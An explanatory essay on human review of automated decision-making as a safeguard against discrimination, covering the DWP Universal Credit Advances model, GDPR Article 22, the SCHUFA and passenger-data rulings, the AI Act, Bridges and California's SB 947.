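# Human Review of Automated Data Processing as a Safeguard Against Discriminatory Social Sorting

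## Social sorting, discrimination and the human reviewer

In human review of automated data processing, a person checks a computer system's assessment of someone, usually before it affects them. Governments and companies use such systems to score people for welfare checks, hiring, lending, border control and policing, and then treat high and low scorers differently. The reviewer, such as a caseworker, recruiter or border officer, can change the result. Many laws require human review, partly to prevent unjustified discrimination and partly so that somebody can explain the decision and answer for it.

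Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests. When the model rates a request as high risk, a DWP official reviews the available information and approves or declines it. DWP does not show the official the rating or disclose that the model picked the file. It also mixes in files from a control group, so that receiving a file is not in itself a sign of fraud.

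DWP has used the model since 2021 (Trendall, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, 2026) and calls the official's decision the "ultimate safeguard". The official checks claims before payment, which is different from a criminal inquiry. DWP stated in a written answer that it uses no AI model "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a second model to choose which Universal Credit claims to re-examine, again with staff making the decisions.

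### From the panoptic sort to social sorting

In 1993, well before machine learning became common, the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described this kind of arrangement as the "panoptic sort". He named it after the panopticon, a prison design in which an unseen inspector might be watching any inmate at any time. *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort* (Crawford, 2022) quotes Gandy's short definition, a process that "sorts individuals on the basis of their estimated value or worth", and lists its three operations as identification, classification and assessment. *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime* (Zimmer, 2006) reproduces his longer definition, in which organisations collect information that people generate in daily life as citizens, employees and consumers, and use it to control those people's access to goods and services.

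The sociologist David Lyon uses "social sorting" to mean the use of personal data to place people in categories that determine how others treat them. Lyon's *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2005) describes the codes used for sorting as "invisible doors" that let people into some events and experiences and keep them out of others. Lyon chose the term partly to move the discussion away from privacy, which treats the matter as one person's problem, and partly to make it less sinister, since sorting does not require a conspiracy. *The End of Privacy?* (Lyon, 2007) gives the classification of South Africa's population under apartheid as an example of sorting that served injustice, but allows that other classifications are innocent or useful. Lyon worried that the criteria for automated sorting become opaque to the public while the results directly affect people's life-chances.

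Gandy and Lyon disagree about whether such a system can be repaired. Gandy held that the panoptic sort is antidemocratic and "cannot be transformed", because it is designed for control. If that is right, a reviewer at the end of the process can soften individual outcomes but do little else. Lyon's view that surveillance is always ambiguous leaves more room for repair, because the effect then depends on which categories an organisation uses and what it does with them. The DWP case gives Lyon some support. The department used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Sorting claimants with the model and other data checks lifted that burden from most people and left a smaller one on those the model flags.

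### Accurate predictions and unfair treatment

Most modern sorting works by profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Even an accurate profile can lead to unfair treatment. Hinsch, in *Differences That Make a Difference*, imagines an employer who hesitates to promote women of a certain age because he knows they leave promising careers for family reasons more often than men do. The statistic may be sound, but it is irrelevant to an ambitious candidate who never considered leaving, and she can fairly object, "Don't judge me by my group!"

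This is statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker cannot easily observe what matters, such as whether a person will stay, and so relies on a group trait that correlates with it. Orwat, in *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, calls the resulting harm injustice by generalisation. This harm is inherent in the method. Gandy (2019) points out in *The Algorithm made me do it!* that designers built criminal justice risk tools for segments of the population with similar histories, and that courts then apply them to individual defendants.

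These harms also add up. If someone's neighbourhood counts against them with a lender, it may also count against them with an insurer and an employer, and each organisation can defend its own prediction. In a later book, Gandy examined how such "rational" discrimination produces cumulative disadvantage for whole groups, including African Americans. A reviewer at the lender sees at most the lender's contribution to that disadvantage.

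None of this makes every distinction unlawful. An employer may prefer the better-qualified applicant, and a university the more able student. Discrimination, in the legal sense, begins when the worse treatment lacks an acceptable justification and involves a protected trait such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age. It takes two forms:

- Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of the protected trait. A welfare office that sent every request from claimants of one ethnic group for extra checks would be doing this.
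- Indirect discrimination works through a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. Suppose the office checked everyone whose bank account was less than a year old. Recent immigrants would bear more of the checks, and the rule's lawfulness would turn on whether the fraud it caught justified that.

A list of forbidden traits does not settle every case, as Hinsch shows with the casting of a Black actor as Martin Luther King. Whether a trait is a respectable reason for a choice depends on the purpose of that choice. This supports including a person in the process, because a score leaves out purpose and context. Yet Hinsch draws nearly the opposite lesson about safeguards, arguing that profiling rules are easier to monitor than human intuition and discretion because programmers write them down explicitly. On this view, a well-built profile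 might protect procedural fairness better than officials left to their own judgement.

### How bias gets into a score

An organisation can exclude protected traits from its data and still sort people by them, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. Lyon gives an example from marketing, in which a Canadian firm divided the country into clusters that marketers could match to postal codes. The firm described the cluster it named "Big City Stress" as having very high unemployment, low household income and a significant "ethnic" presence. A company that gives worse service to those postal codes also gives worse service to the ethnic minorities who live there, without recording anyone's ethnicity.

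Bias can therefore enter through the choice of features, which outsiders often cannot inspect. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into the Advances model after complaints about its treatment of some nationalities. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted the department's assurance that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and closed the matter. But the department's own statistics show that the model flags non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. The model may be using a proxy for nationality, or the rate of fraudulent requests may really differ between the groups. DWP has publicly described the inputs only as "claim characteristics", which is too vague to decide between these explanations.

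A model can also learn to discriminate from past data. If officials refused one group's requests too readily, a model trained on those refusals will learn to flag that group. The model's output can then make the bias worse. *The feedback loop of statistical discrimination* gives the example of predictive policing, where police send more patrols to a neighbourhood because of a forecast, detect more crime there, and so produce new records that confirm the forecast. In hiring, an algorithm trained mostly on data about graduates of one college judges them more accurately than other applicants, which leads the employer to hire more of them.

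Developers also have to choose a target, the quantity the model is trained to predict. Nobody has a complete record of who committed fraud, so they use something they can count. In the DWP case, that is the outcome of past requests, which largely depends on officials' decisions. The department also counts a flag as correct when an official later declines the request. This is a reasonable working measure, but an official who is unfairly strict with one group will make the model's flags against that group look more accurate than they are.

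### Where a person can step in

People oversee automated systems at two levels. In case-level review, a person checks one result at a time, as the DWP official does, and needs the claimant's documents. System-level oversight means checking a system's results across many people, including differences between groups, and requires thousands of outcomes with each person's protected traits recorded. Orwat notes that an analyst can often find evidence of discrimination in the outcomes without examining the software.

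Writers on automation also classify oversight by how closely a person is involved in each decision. With a human in the loop, no result takes effect until a person has reviewed or approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person monitors it and can step in or switch it off. A human over the loop sets the system's purpose and limits and decides whether it should run, though usage of this last term varies. Counsel's *good decision making ai adm in welfare benefits* uses "human-in-the-loop" for any automated decision-making with human input, a definition that covers the Advances model. On the stricter definition, only part of the system qualifies. DWP's promise that a human always decides applies to the requests that the model flags. The rest can go through automatically, except those picked out by other fraud controls and a random sample that officials check for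 cases the model missed.

People can intervene at three stages. Before deployment, developers and managers choose the target, the features and the score above which a case goes to a reviewer, and they can decline to use the system. Before a result takes effect, a reviewer can override it. After the decision, the affected person can appeal and have someone else look again. Each stage has gaps. For example, DWP lets claimants appeal a refused advance in the ordinary way, but has no separate process for the model. A claimant can contest the refusal but has no obvious way to contest the selection that led to it. Someone who was flagged, checked and then paid a day late has no refusal to appeal.

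### Measuring a difference between groups

System-level oversight needs a number, and a common one is the parity ratio: one group's rate of an outcome divided by another group's rate of the same outcome. Equal rates give a ratio of 1. Suppose an employer's software shortlists 30 of 100 female applicants and 50 of 100 male applicants:

> Rates: 30 ÷ 100 = 0.30 for women, and 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 for men  
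> Parity ratio: 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

US employment regulators use an "80% rule", which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a selection procedure may be harming a group. This is a rule of thumb, because a ratio of 0.75 can have a lawful explanation and discrimination can still occur at 0.85. When the outcome is a burden instead of a benefit, the worrying ratios are above 1, and the equivalent threshold is 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25.

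DWP applies both limits in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment of the Advances model. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals. Flags on non-UK nationals ended in refusal 0.97 times as often as flags on UK nationals, a difference that chance could explain. A flag was therefore about as reliable for one group as for the other. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals so much more often, the share of them who were flagged and then cleared by an official was also more than twice the share among UK nationals. DWP does not count nationality as a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 includes it in the definition of race.

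The figures for age are harder to defend. The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused the older group's flagged requests 0.58 times as often as the younger group's. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as it should and promised to retrain it, but judged the overall risk of discrimination to be minimal.

There are no ratios for race, sex, disability or the other protected traits. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions, and DWP does not analyse a trait when fewer than 70% have done so. Trendall quotes evidence from Amnesty International, which argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That seems a fair description so far, and it considerably weakens DWP's reassurance, because the finding of minimal concern covers only the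 traits that DWP could analyse.

### How reviewers can go wrong

The reviewer adds separate problems. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), written for US government auditors, distinguishes flaws in a fraud model from the habits of the examiners who act on its output, and treats those habits as predictable when examiners are under pressure. Three of these habits recur in research on human review.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated result even when other available information shows it is wrong. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, whom Gandy quotes, wrote that it turns a program's suggested answer into "a trusted final decision". Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Selective adherence means following automated advice when it matches one's existing beliefs about a group and ignoring it when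 it does not.

DWP's practice of hiding the risk rating guards against automation bias, because officials cannot defer to a score they cannot see. It protects less against officials' own beliefs about claimants, because the file still shows who the claimant is. Selective adherence is also the hardest of the three to detect from totals. A reviewer who overrides a fifth of all flags may look independent and careful, but if those overrides are mostly for people in one group, the review has created a disparity that was not in the model's flags.

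## What laws and courts require of human review

Lawmakers began to require human review before most research on reviewers' behaviour existed. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for any decision that assessed a person's behaviour, and an EU directive extended the idea to other decisions in 1995, as Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). EU law now uses two main designs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person. The AI Act of 2024 regulates the system itself and requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

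### A person as the way out of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

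Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to a decision if a person takes a real part in it before it is made. Where the article does apply, review by a person afterwards is a safeguard. So once an organisation has such a reviewer in place before decisions are made, the people it sorts lose the Article 22 right to ask for human intervention, although the GDPR's general duties of fairness and transparency still protect them.

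Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations could easily avoid it if any human involvement counted. Europe's data protection authorities partly addressed this in their 2017 guidelines, which ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A 2025 consultation paper, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, repeats their warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

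Article 22 does not require the reviewer to prevent discrimination. A caseworker who has full authority, reads the whole file and agrees with a biased score still meets its requirements. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says organisations should prevent discriminatory effects, but a recital creates no duty by itself. Article 22 does limit the use of especially sensitive data, such as health and ethnicity, in solely automated decisions, but it does not mention proxies such as postcodes, and the list of sensitive data includes neither sex nor age. The companion directive for police work goes further by prohibiting profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

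In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The data protection authorities had read the article as a prohibition with exceptions. The Commission's version would instead list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal had not changed the law by October 2026, when Rijo presented Article 22 in its original form and described the rewrite as something the Commission had "tried".

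### When the score is the decision

An organisation can also try to stay outside Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, works this way. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that it merely supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. On that view, the applicant could not get a full explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not made the decision.

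The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this view in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal, so having a person at the lender made little difference.

SCHUFA shifts attention from whether a reviewer was present to whether the reviewer influenced the decision. An investigator can partly check this by counting how often a lender's records show staff departing from the score. However, the Court set no threshold, and its ruling covers only scores that somebody relies on. DWP's officials never see the risk rating on a request for a benefit advance, so the department could argue that nobody relies on it when refusing one. The rating still determines whose request goes to an official and who waits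 for the result. British courts also need not follow new EU rulings, though they may take them into account.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the low ratings persisted. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

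The fine does not settle how much human involvement is enough. The French regulator CNIL, which helped with the investigation, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention". The case would have been harder if there had been any human reviewer.

Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Customers' ratings can reflect their prejudices, and a reviewer who checked only that a driver's average was below the cut-off would have left any prejudice in place.

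### Oversight as a design duty

The AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk. They include filtering job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness, assessing their eligibility for public benefits, and certain tasks in policing, asylum and border control. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate, to:

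- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

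Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as live facial recognition. The user may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in these fields, so the exception removes much of the rule's value.

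Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list that profiles people remains high-risk even when a recruiter or caseworker makes the final decision. This is the Act's main advance on the GDPR, where a human decision can take a case outside Article 22. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats the GDPR as the foundation and the AI Act as the next step.

Article 14 requires that people be able to notice and correct a bad result and that they be aware of automation bias. A reviewer could meet both conditions and still fail to correct a bad result or resist the bias. The article also does not mention selective adherence. Article 10 of the Act deals with bias more directly by requiring developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. That examination does not cover the reviewers, so it would miss a disparity that they create.

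The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone who sorts job applicants or benefit claimants.

### What the passenger-data ruling asks of reviewers

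The Court of Justice gave its most detailed account of a reviewer's task in a case about air travel. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their passengers' booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with pre-determined criteria, which describe features that investigators associate with terrorism or serious crime. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of the scheme, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice. In June 2022, the Court upheld the directive (case C-817/19), but only by reading strict conditions into it.

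A member of the unit's staff must examine every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. The Court regarded this as essential because the software produced a substantial number of false matches. The unit must not pass on a match if the review gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if staff have reason to believe that the automated processing leads to discriminatory results. An authority that receives a match may not act against the passenger based only on the automated result. Where appropriate, it must prefer the reviewer's finding to the software's.

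The Court also required each state to give reviewers clear and precise rules to guide their judgement, so that practice within the unit is uniform and respects the principle of non-discrimination. The unit must set objective criteria that allow staff to check whether the passenger may really be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated processing, including its databases and pre-determined criteria, is free from discrimination. The unit must also keep records of the individual reviews and the automated processing, so that supervisors can later verify that both were lawful.

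The software's criteria may not rely on race, religion or other sensitive traits, and neutrally worded criteria may not put people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must also take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against. Because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It reasoned that people might be unable to explain why such a system had produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless and deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

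Lawyers can still argue about whether the ruling covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze, since it no longer changes by itself. But the Court's concern about unexplained matches applies to many frozen models too. The ruling interprets one directive on passenger data, and does not prohibit a welfare agency from using machine learning.

This test gives the individual reviewer more responsibility for detecting discrimination than any other described here. Critics of the judgment object that the Court looked for discrimination in the software and overlooked the risk that manual review adds its own. Reviewers see a passenger's name, route and payment details, so a reviewer with a common prejudice might dismiss an odd itinerary under a familiar name but forward the same itinerary under a foreign-sounding one.

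This criticism is largely right, although the Court did demand uniform, non-discriminatory practice from reviewers. It did not provide a way to check whether they comply, and it did not require anyone to compare how often they clear passengers from different groups. The directive also forbids the units to process passenger data that reveal race or religion, so a unit that wanted to make this comparison would have little data to use.

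### The "human failsafe" and the equality duty

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a British court considered whether careful reviewers excuse an organisation from testing its software. The case concerned live facial recognition at large public events in Wales. Cameras captured the faces of passers-by, and software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. When the software found a possible match, a police officer compared the two images and decided whether to alert colleagues nearby. Officers would stop someone only if two people, at least one of them a police officer, had decided to act on the match.

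Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, argued that the force had broken the public sector equality duty. This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they adopt a policy. The lower court had rejected the argument, partly because of the "human failsafe". The Court of Appeal disagreed, and gave two reasons in paragraph 185 of its judgment:

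- The equality duty concerns the process by which an authority adopts and runs a policy. A check on individual matches affects the outcome of single cases, so it cannot stand in for that process.
- Human beings also make mistakes, particularly when they identify people. The judges pointed to the warning that criminal courts give juries about mistaken identification by witnesses.

They added that the failsafe did not address Bridges's main complaint, which was that the force had never found out for itself whether the software might be biased.

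One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts and reported no sign of bias by sex or ethnicity. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false (66%), and of the 102 alerts for women, 84 were false (82%). The officer noted that many of the false alerts for women were matches to two women on the watchlist with very generic features. Of all the false alerts, 98.5% concerned people he classed as "white north European".

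The judges found that these were the wrong statistics because they covered only people who had triggered an alert. To test for bias, an analyst needs each group's false alerts as a share of everyone in that group who walked past the cameras. The 84 false alerts for women would be 1 in 500 if 42,000 women had passed, but 1 in 5,000 if 420,000 had. Nobody could know which rate was nearer the truth, because the system immediately deleted the data of people it did not match. This protected privacy but removed the evidence needed to test for discrimination. The same difficulty arises with the passenger data.

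A manager at the manufacturer stated that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but kept the exact composition secret for commercial reasons. The judges called the secrecy understandable but held that it did not allow the police to meet a duty they could not delegate.

The Court of Appeal did not find that the software was biased. The equality duty requires reasonable steps to find out whether software is biased, not proof that it is free of bias. This modest standard binds only public bodies and others that carry out public functions, so a bank or private employer can ignore it. Still, the judgment establishes that case-level review cannot replace system-level oversight, even with two people in the loop, an arrangement much like the one the AI Act later adopted for biometric matches. The judgment also bears on DWP's assessment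 of the Advances model, which contains no results by race, sex or disability. A court might well ask whether the department has taken reasonable steps to obtain them.

### Newer British tests, and the gap between them

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now take significant decisions by solely automated means for most purposes, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. For such decisions, Article 22C entitles the affected person to be told about the decision, put their side of the case, have a human intervene and challenge the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, dates these safeguards to 5 February 2026.

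A decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the data protection regulator (ICO), explains that a person must be able to have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The final Act lets ministers define meaningful involvement by regulation. While the law was still a bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that this power might let the government waive restrictions where a reviewer cannot practicably influence the technology.

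The ICO applied its test to employers who use recruitment software. Most believed that the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates themselves. The ICO concluded that many of the decisions were in practice solely automated. In its main example, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

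The test applies to each candidate, not to the process as a whole. If the software wrongly gives low scores to one group, its members will be concentrated among the reds. Because the manager looks least at the reds, the candidates who most need a review are the least likely to get one.

An employer can either accept that its decisions are automated and provide the Article 22C safeguards, or make sure that a manager properly considers every candidate. If it does the second, the safeguards do not apply, even where the software strongly influences the result. Huq identifies this as a gap in the protection of people subject to AI-assisted decisions. For example, if DWP refused a claimant an advance after an official had properly checked the case, the claimant could still use the ordinary appeal, but Article 22C would give them no right to information about the model's part in the decision.

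Huq proposes to fill the gap for public bodies with an older rule of English law. Since *Tameside*, a case from the 1970s, officials have had a duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision. Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The argument fits well with *Bridges*, which also required an authority to look beyond the individual case. But judges intervene under *Tameside* only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, so a limited inquiry might satisfy the duty.

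The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter rule. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and warned that the risks are particularly acute for minority groups. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be well informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view.

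The committee's test adds independence, which concerns how a reviewer reaches a conclusion, whereas the ICO's test concerns what a reviewer can do. Hiding the risk rating, as DWP does, is one way to pursue independence. The committee's proposals are not law. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026) presents a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator as the centre of the plan. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence for both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

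### Corroboration in California

California's Senate Bill 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must "corroborate" the decision. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the No Robo Bosses Act. His announcement, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (California Senate, 2026), described it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

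The reviewer must use the data behind the output or other relevant evidence, such as a manager's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. This is stronger than a power to override, because the employer cannot use the output unless a person finds support for it. The employee must receive notice that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and can ask for a description of the data about them.

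SB 947 also helps employees prove their case. Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. GovBuddy's text sets the civil penalty at $500 per violation, which is small for a large company. A union can agree to waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers in other ways.

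The law's weak point is what it accepts as corroboration. A reviewer may use the same data that produced the output, and customer reviews may be part of the supporting evidence. Suppose software recommends dismissing a driver because of low ratings, and the ratings are low because some customers dislike the driver's accent. A reviewer who reads those customers' comments will find ample corroboration. The law forbids employers from using automated systems to infer an employee's protected status or in ways that break civil rights law. But it does not require them to compare outcomes between groups, and it does not cover hiring.

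### How the tests compare

The laws and rulings differ in what they ask of the reviewer and in what they ask about discrimination.

| Test | What it asks of the reviewer | What it asks about discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2017 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the result | No specific check in the article |
| SCHUFA (C-634/21) | Enough independence that the score does not in effect decide | No specific check |
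| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and a system they can understand and override | No check of reviewers; developers examine their data under Article 10 |
| Passenger data (C-817/19) | Individual review of every match, under clear criteria and with records | Reviewers check the automated processing for discrimination |
| UK equality duty, after *Bridges* | No particular form of review; a reviewer does not satisfy the duty | The authority takes reasonable steps to find out about bias |
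| UK Articles 22A and 22C | Real influence, authority, discretion and competence | No specific check |
| California SB 947 | Corroboration from data or other evidence | Compliance with civil rights law, with no set method |

Read literally, "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR and in SB 947 would require only that a person be present. Regulators rejected that reading of the GDPR, and California's legislature added a duty to corroborate. Uber did not meet even the literal requirement. Most current rules require the reviewer to have authority and information, and they differ mainly in how an outsider could tell whether the reviewer had them. The SCHUFA judgment and the ICO's guidance are the most useful on this point because both cover what the reviewer did with the score as well as the reviewer's job description.

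Only two of the tests directly address discrimination. The passenger-data ruling makes reviewers responsible for checking for it, while *Bridges* gives that responsibility to the authority that runs the system. Neither requires proof that discrimination has been prevented. The passenger-data ruling comes closer to doing so in individual cases, because a unit must hold back a match when its staff have reason to suspect a discriminatory result. *Bridges* is more likely to uncover a pattern across a population, because it requires the authority to seek information about the software as a whole.

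The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when a person is actively involved and has the power to improve decisions, and "effective" when that involvement has a tangible positive impact, such as preventing harm or promoting fairness. Most of the legal tests require only meaningful oversight. To meet the standard for effective oversight, an organisation would have to compare its results for each group before and after review, which none of these laws or rulings explicitly requires.

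## How human review is meant to make automated decisions accountable and explainable

Most of these laws and rulings set out the powers a reviewer must have but do not explain why human review should improve the decision. Writers on oversight give several reasons, and each depends on different facts. In *Better together?*, an article on fairness and the AI Act, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three in the literature: reviewers can correct bias, they give the public somebody to hold accountable, and they bring empathy to a decision. The computer scientist Reuben Binns discusses another reason, individual justice, which applies even when the software is unbiased.

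### Correcting biased results

The most familiar argument for human review is that reviewers can filter out biased results. This holds only if software sometimes produces such results, reviewers can recognise them, and the reviewers' changes remove more unfairness than they add.

Corrêa and colleagues give the example of officers who check software results on air passengers. One official justification for these checks is that officers can counterbalance bias in the software. But officers may rely too heavily on the results, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge them. The arrangement is also contradictory, because organisations adopt these systems to handle large amounts of data better than people do, and then ask people to catch the systems' mistakes.

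The last premise depends on who the reviewer is. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This reviewer would have all the authority the law could require, but would use it to discriminate.

### Individual justice

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes individual justice as the idea that organisations should assess people on their own qualities and circumstances rather than on generalisations about groups. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who held that general rules cannot deal correctly with everything people do. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

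The argument for human review assumes that people deserve to be assessed as individuals. A model cannot do this, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. A human reviewer can consider facts the model leaves out and weigh mitigating circumstances. Binns points out that the problem remains even in models that computer scientists call "individually fair", which give similar people similar results. These models still generalise, though about smaller groups, so more detailed data would not remove the need for a human reviewer.

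Suppose two people ask for a benefit advance, and both opened their bank accounts last month. One opened hers after leaving a violent partner who controlled the family's money. A model that records only the age of the account treats the two alike, but an official who reads her explanation can tell them apart.

This attention to circumstances can conflict with consistency, the principle that similar cases should be treated alike. If officials hear some claimants' stories and not others', they will treat similar people differently. Claimants who write fluent English may explain themselves better, and the resulting differences in treatment could correlate with ethnicity.

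It is also uncertain whether people decide case by case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees, which are short sequences of questions, can accurately model judges' bail decisions from a few cues. If judges generalise this much, a caseworker with a long queue may do so too. However, a tree could predict most decisions correctly and still miss the few unusual cases where individual justice matters most. The finding therefore weakens the argument for reviewing everyone more than the argument for letting people with unusual circumstances ask for a review.

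### Someone who must give reasons

A third argument is that organisations owe an explanation to the people they judge. In *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, Binns uses the idea of public reason, from political philosophy, to say what kind of explanation is good enough. Public reason requires, roughly, that those in power justify their decisions by principles that people with different values could all accept. A reviewer would have to say what the claimant's documents lacked and why that matters for an advance, because "the computer rated you high risk" does not meet this standard.

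Software also has no legal personality. It cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of punishment cannot deter it. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that oversight helps place responsibility on people or organisations that the law can reach.

This conclusion is only partly convincing, because the law can hold an organisation accountable even if it has no reviewers. The Dutch authority fined Uber for suspending drivers whose cases no person had examined. Human review adds a person who has looked at the particular case and can answer questions about it.

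### Dignity and empathy

Empathy can lead to a fairer result. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns that the student has a learning disability, has undiagnosed mental health problems or is caring for siblings. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange support, whereas a system that applies fixed standards would penalise the student. This example depends on a conversation, but officials who check benefit advances work from files and no longer meet every claimant. A reviewer may also sympathise more easily with people whose lives resemble their own.

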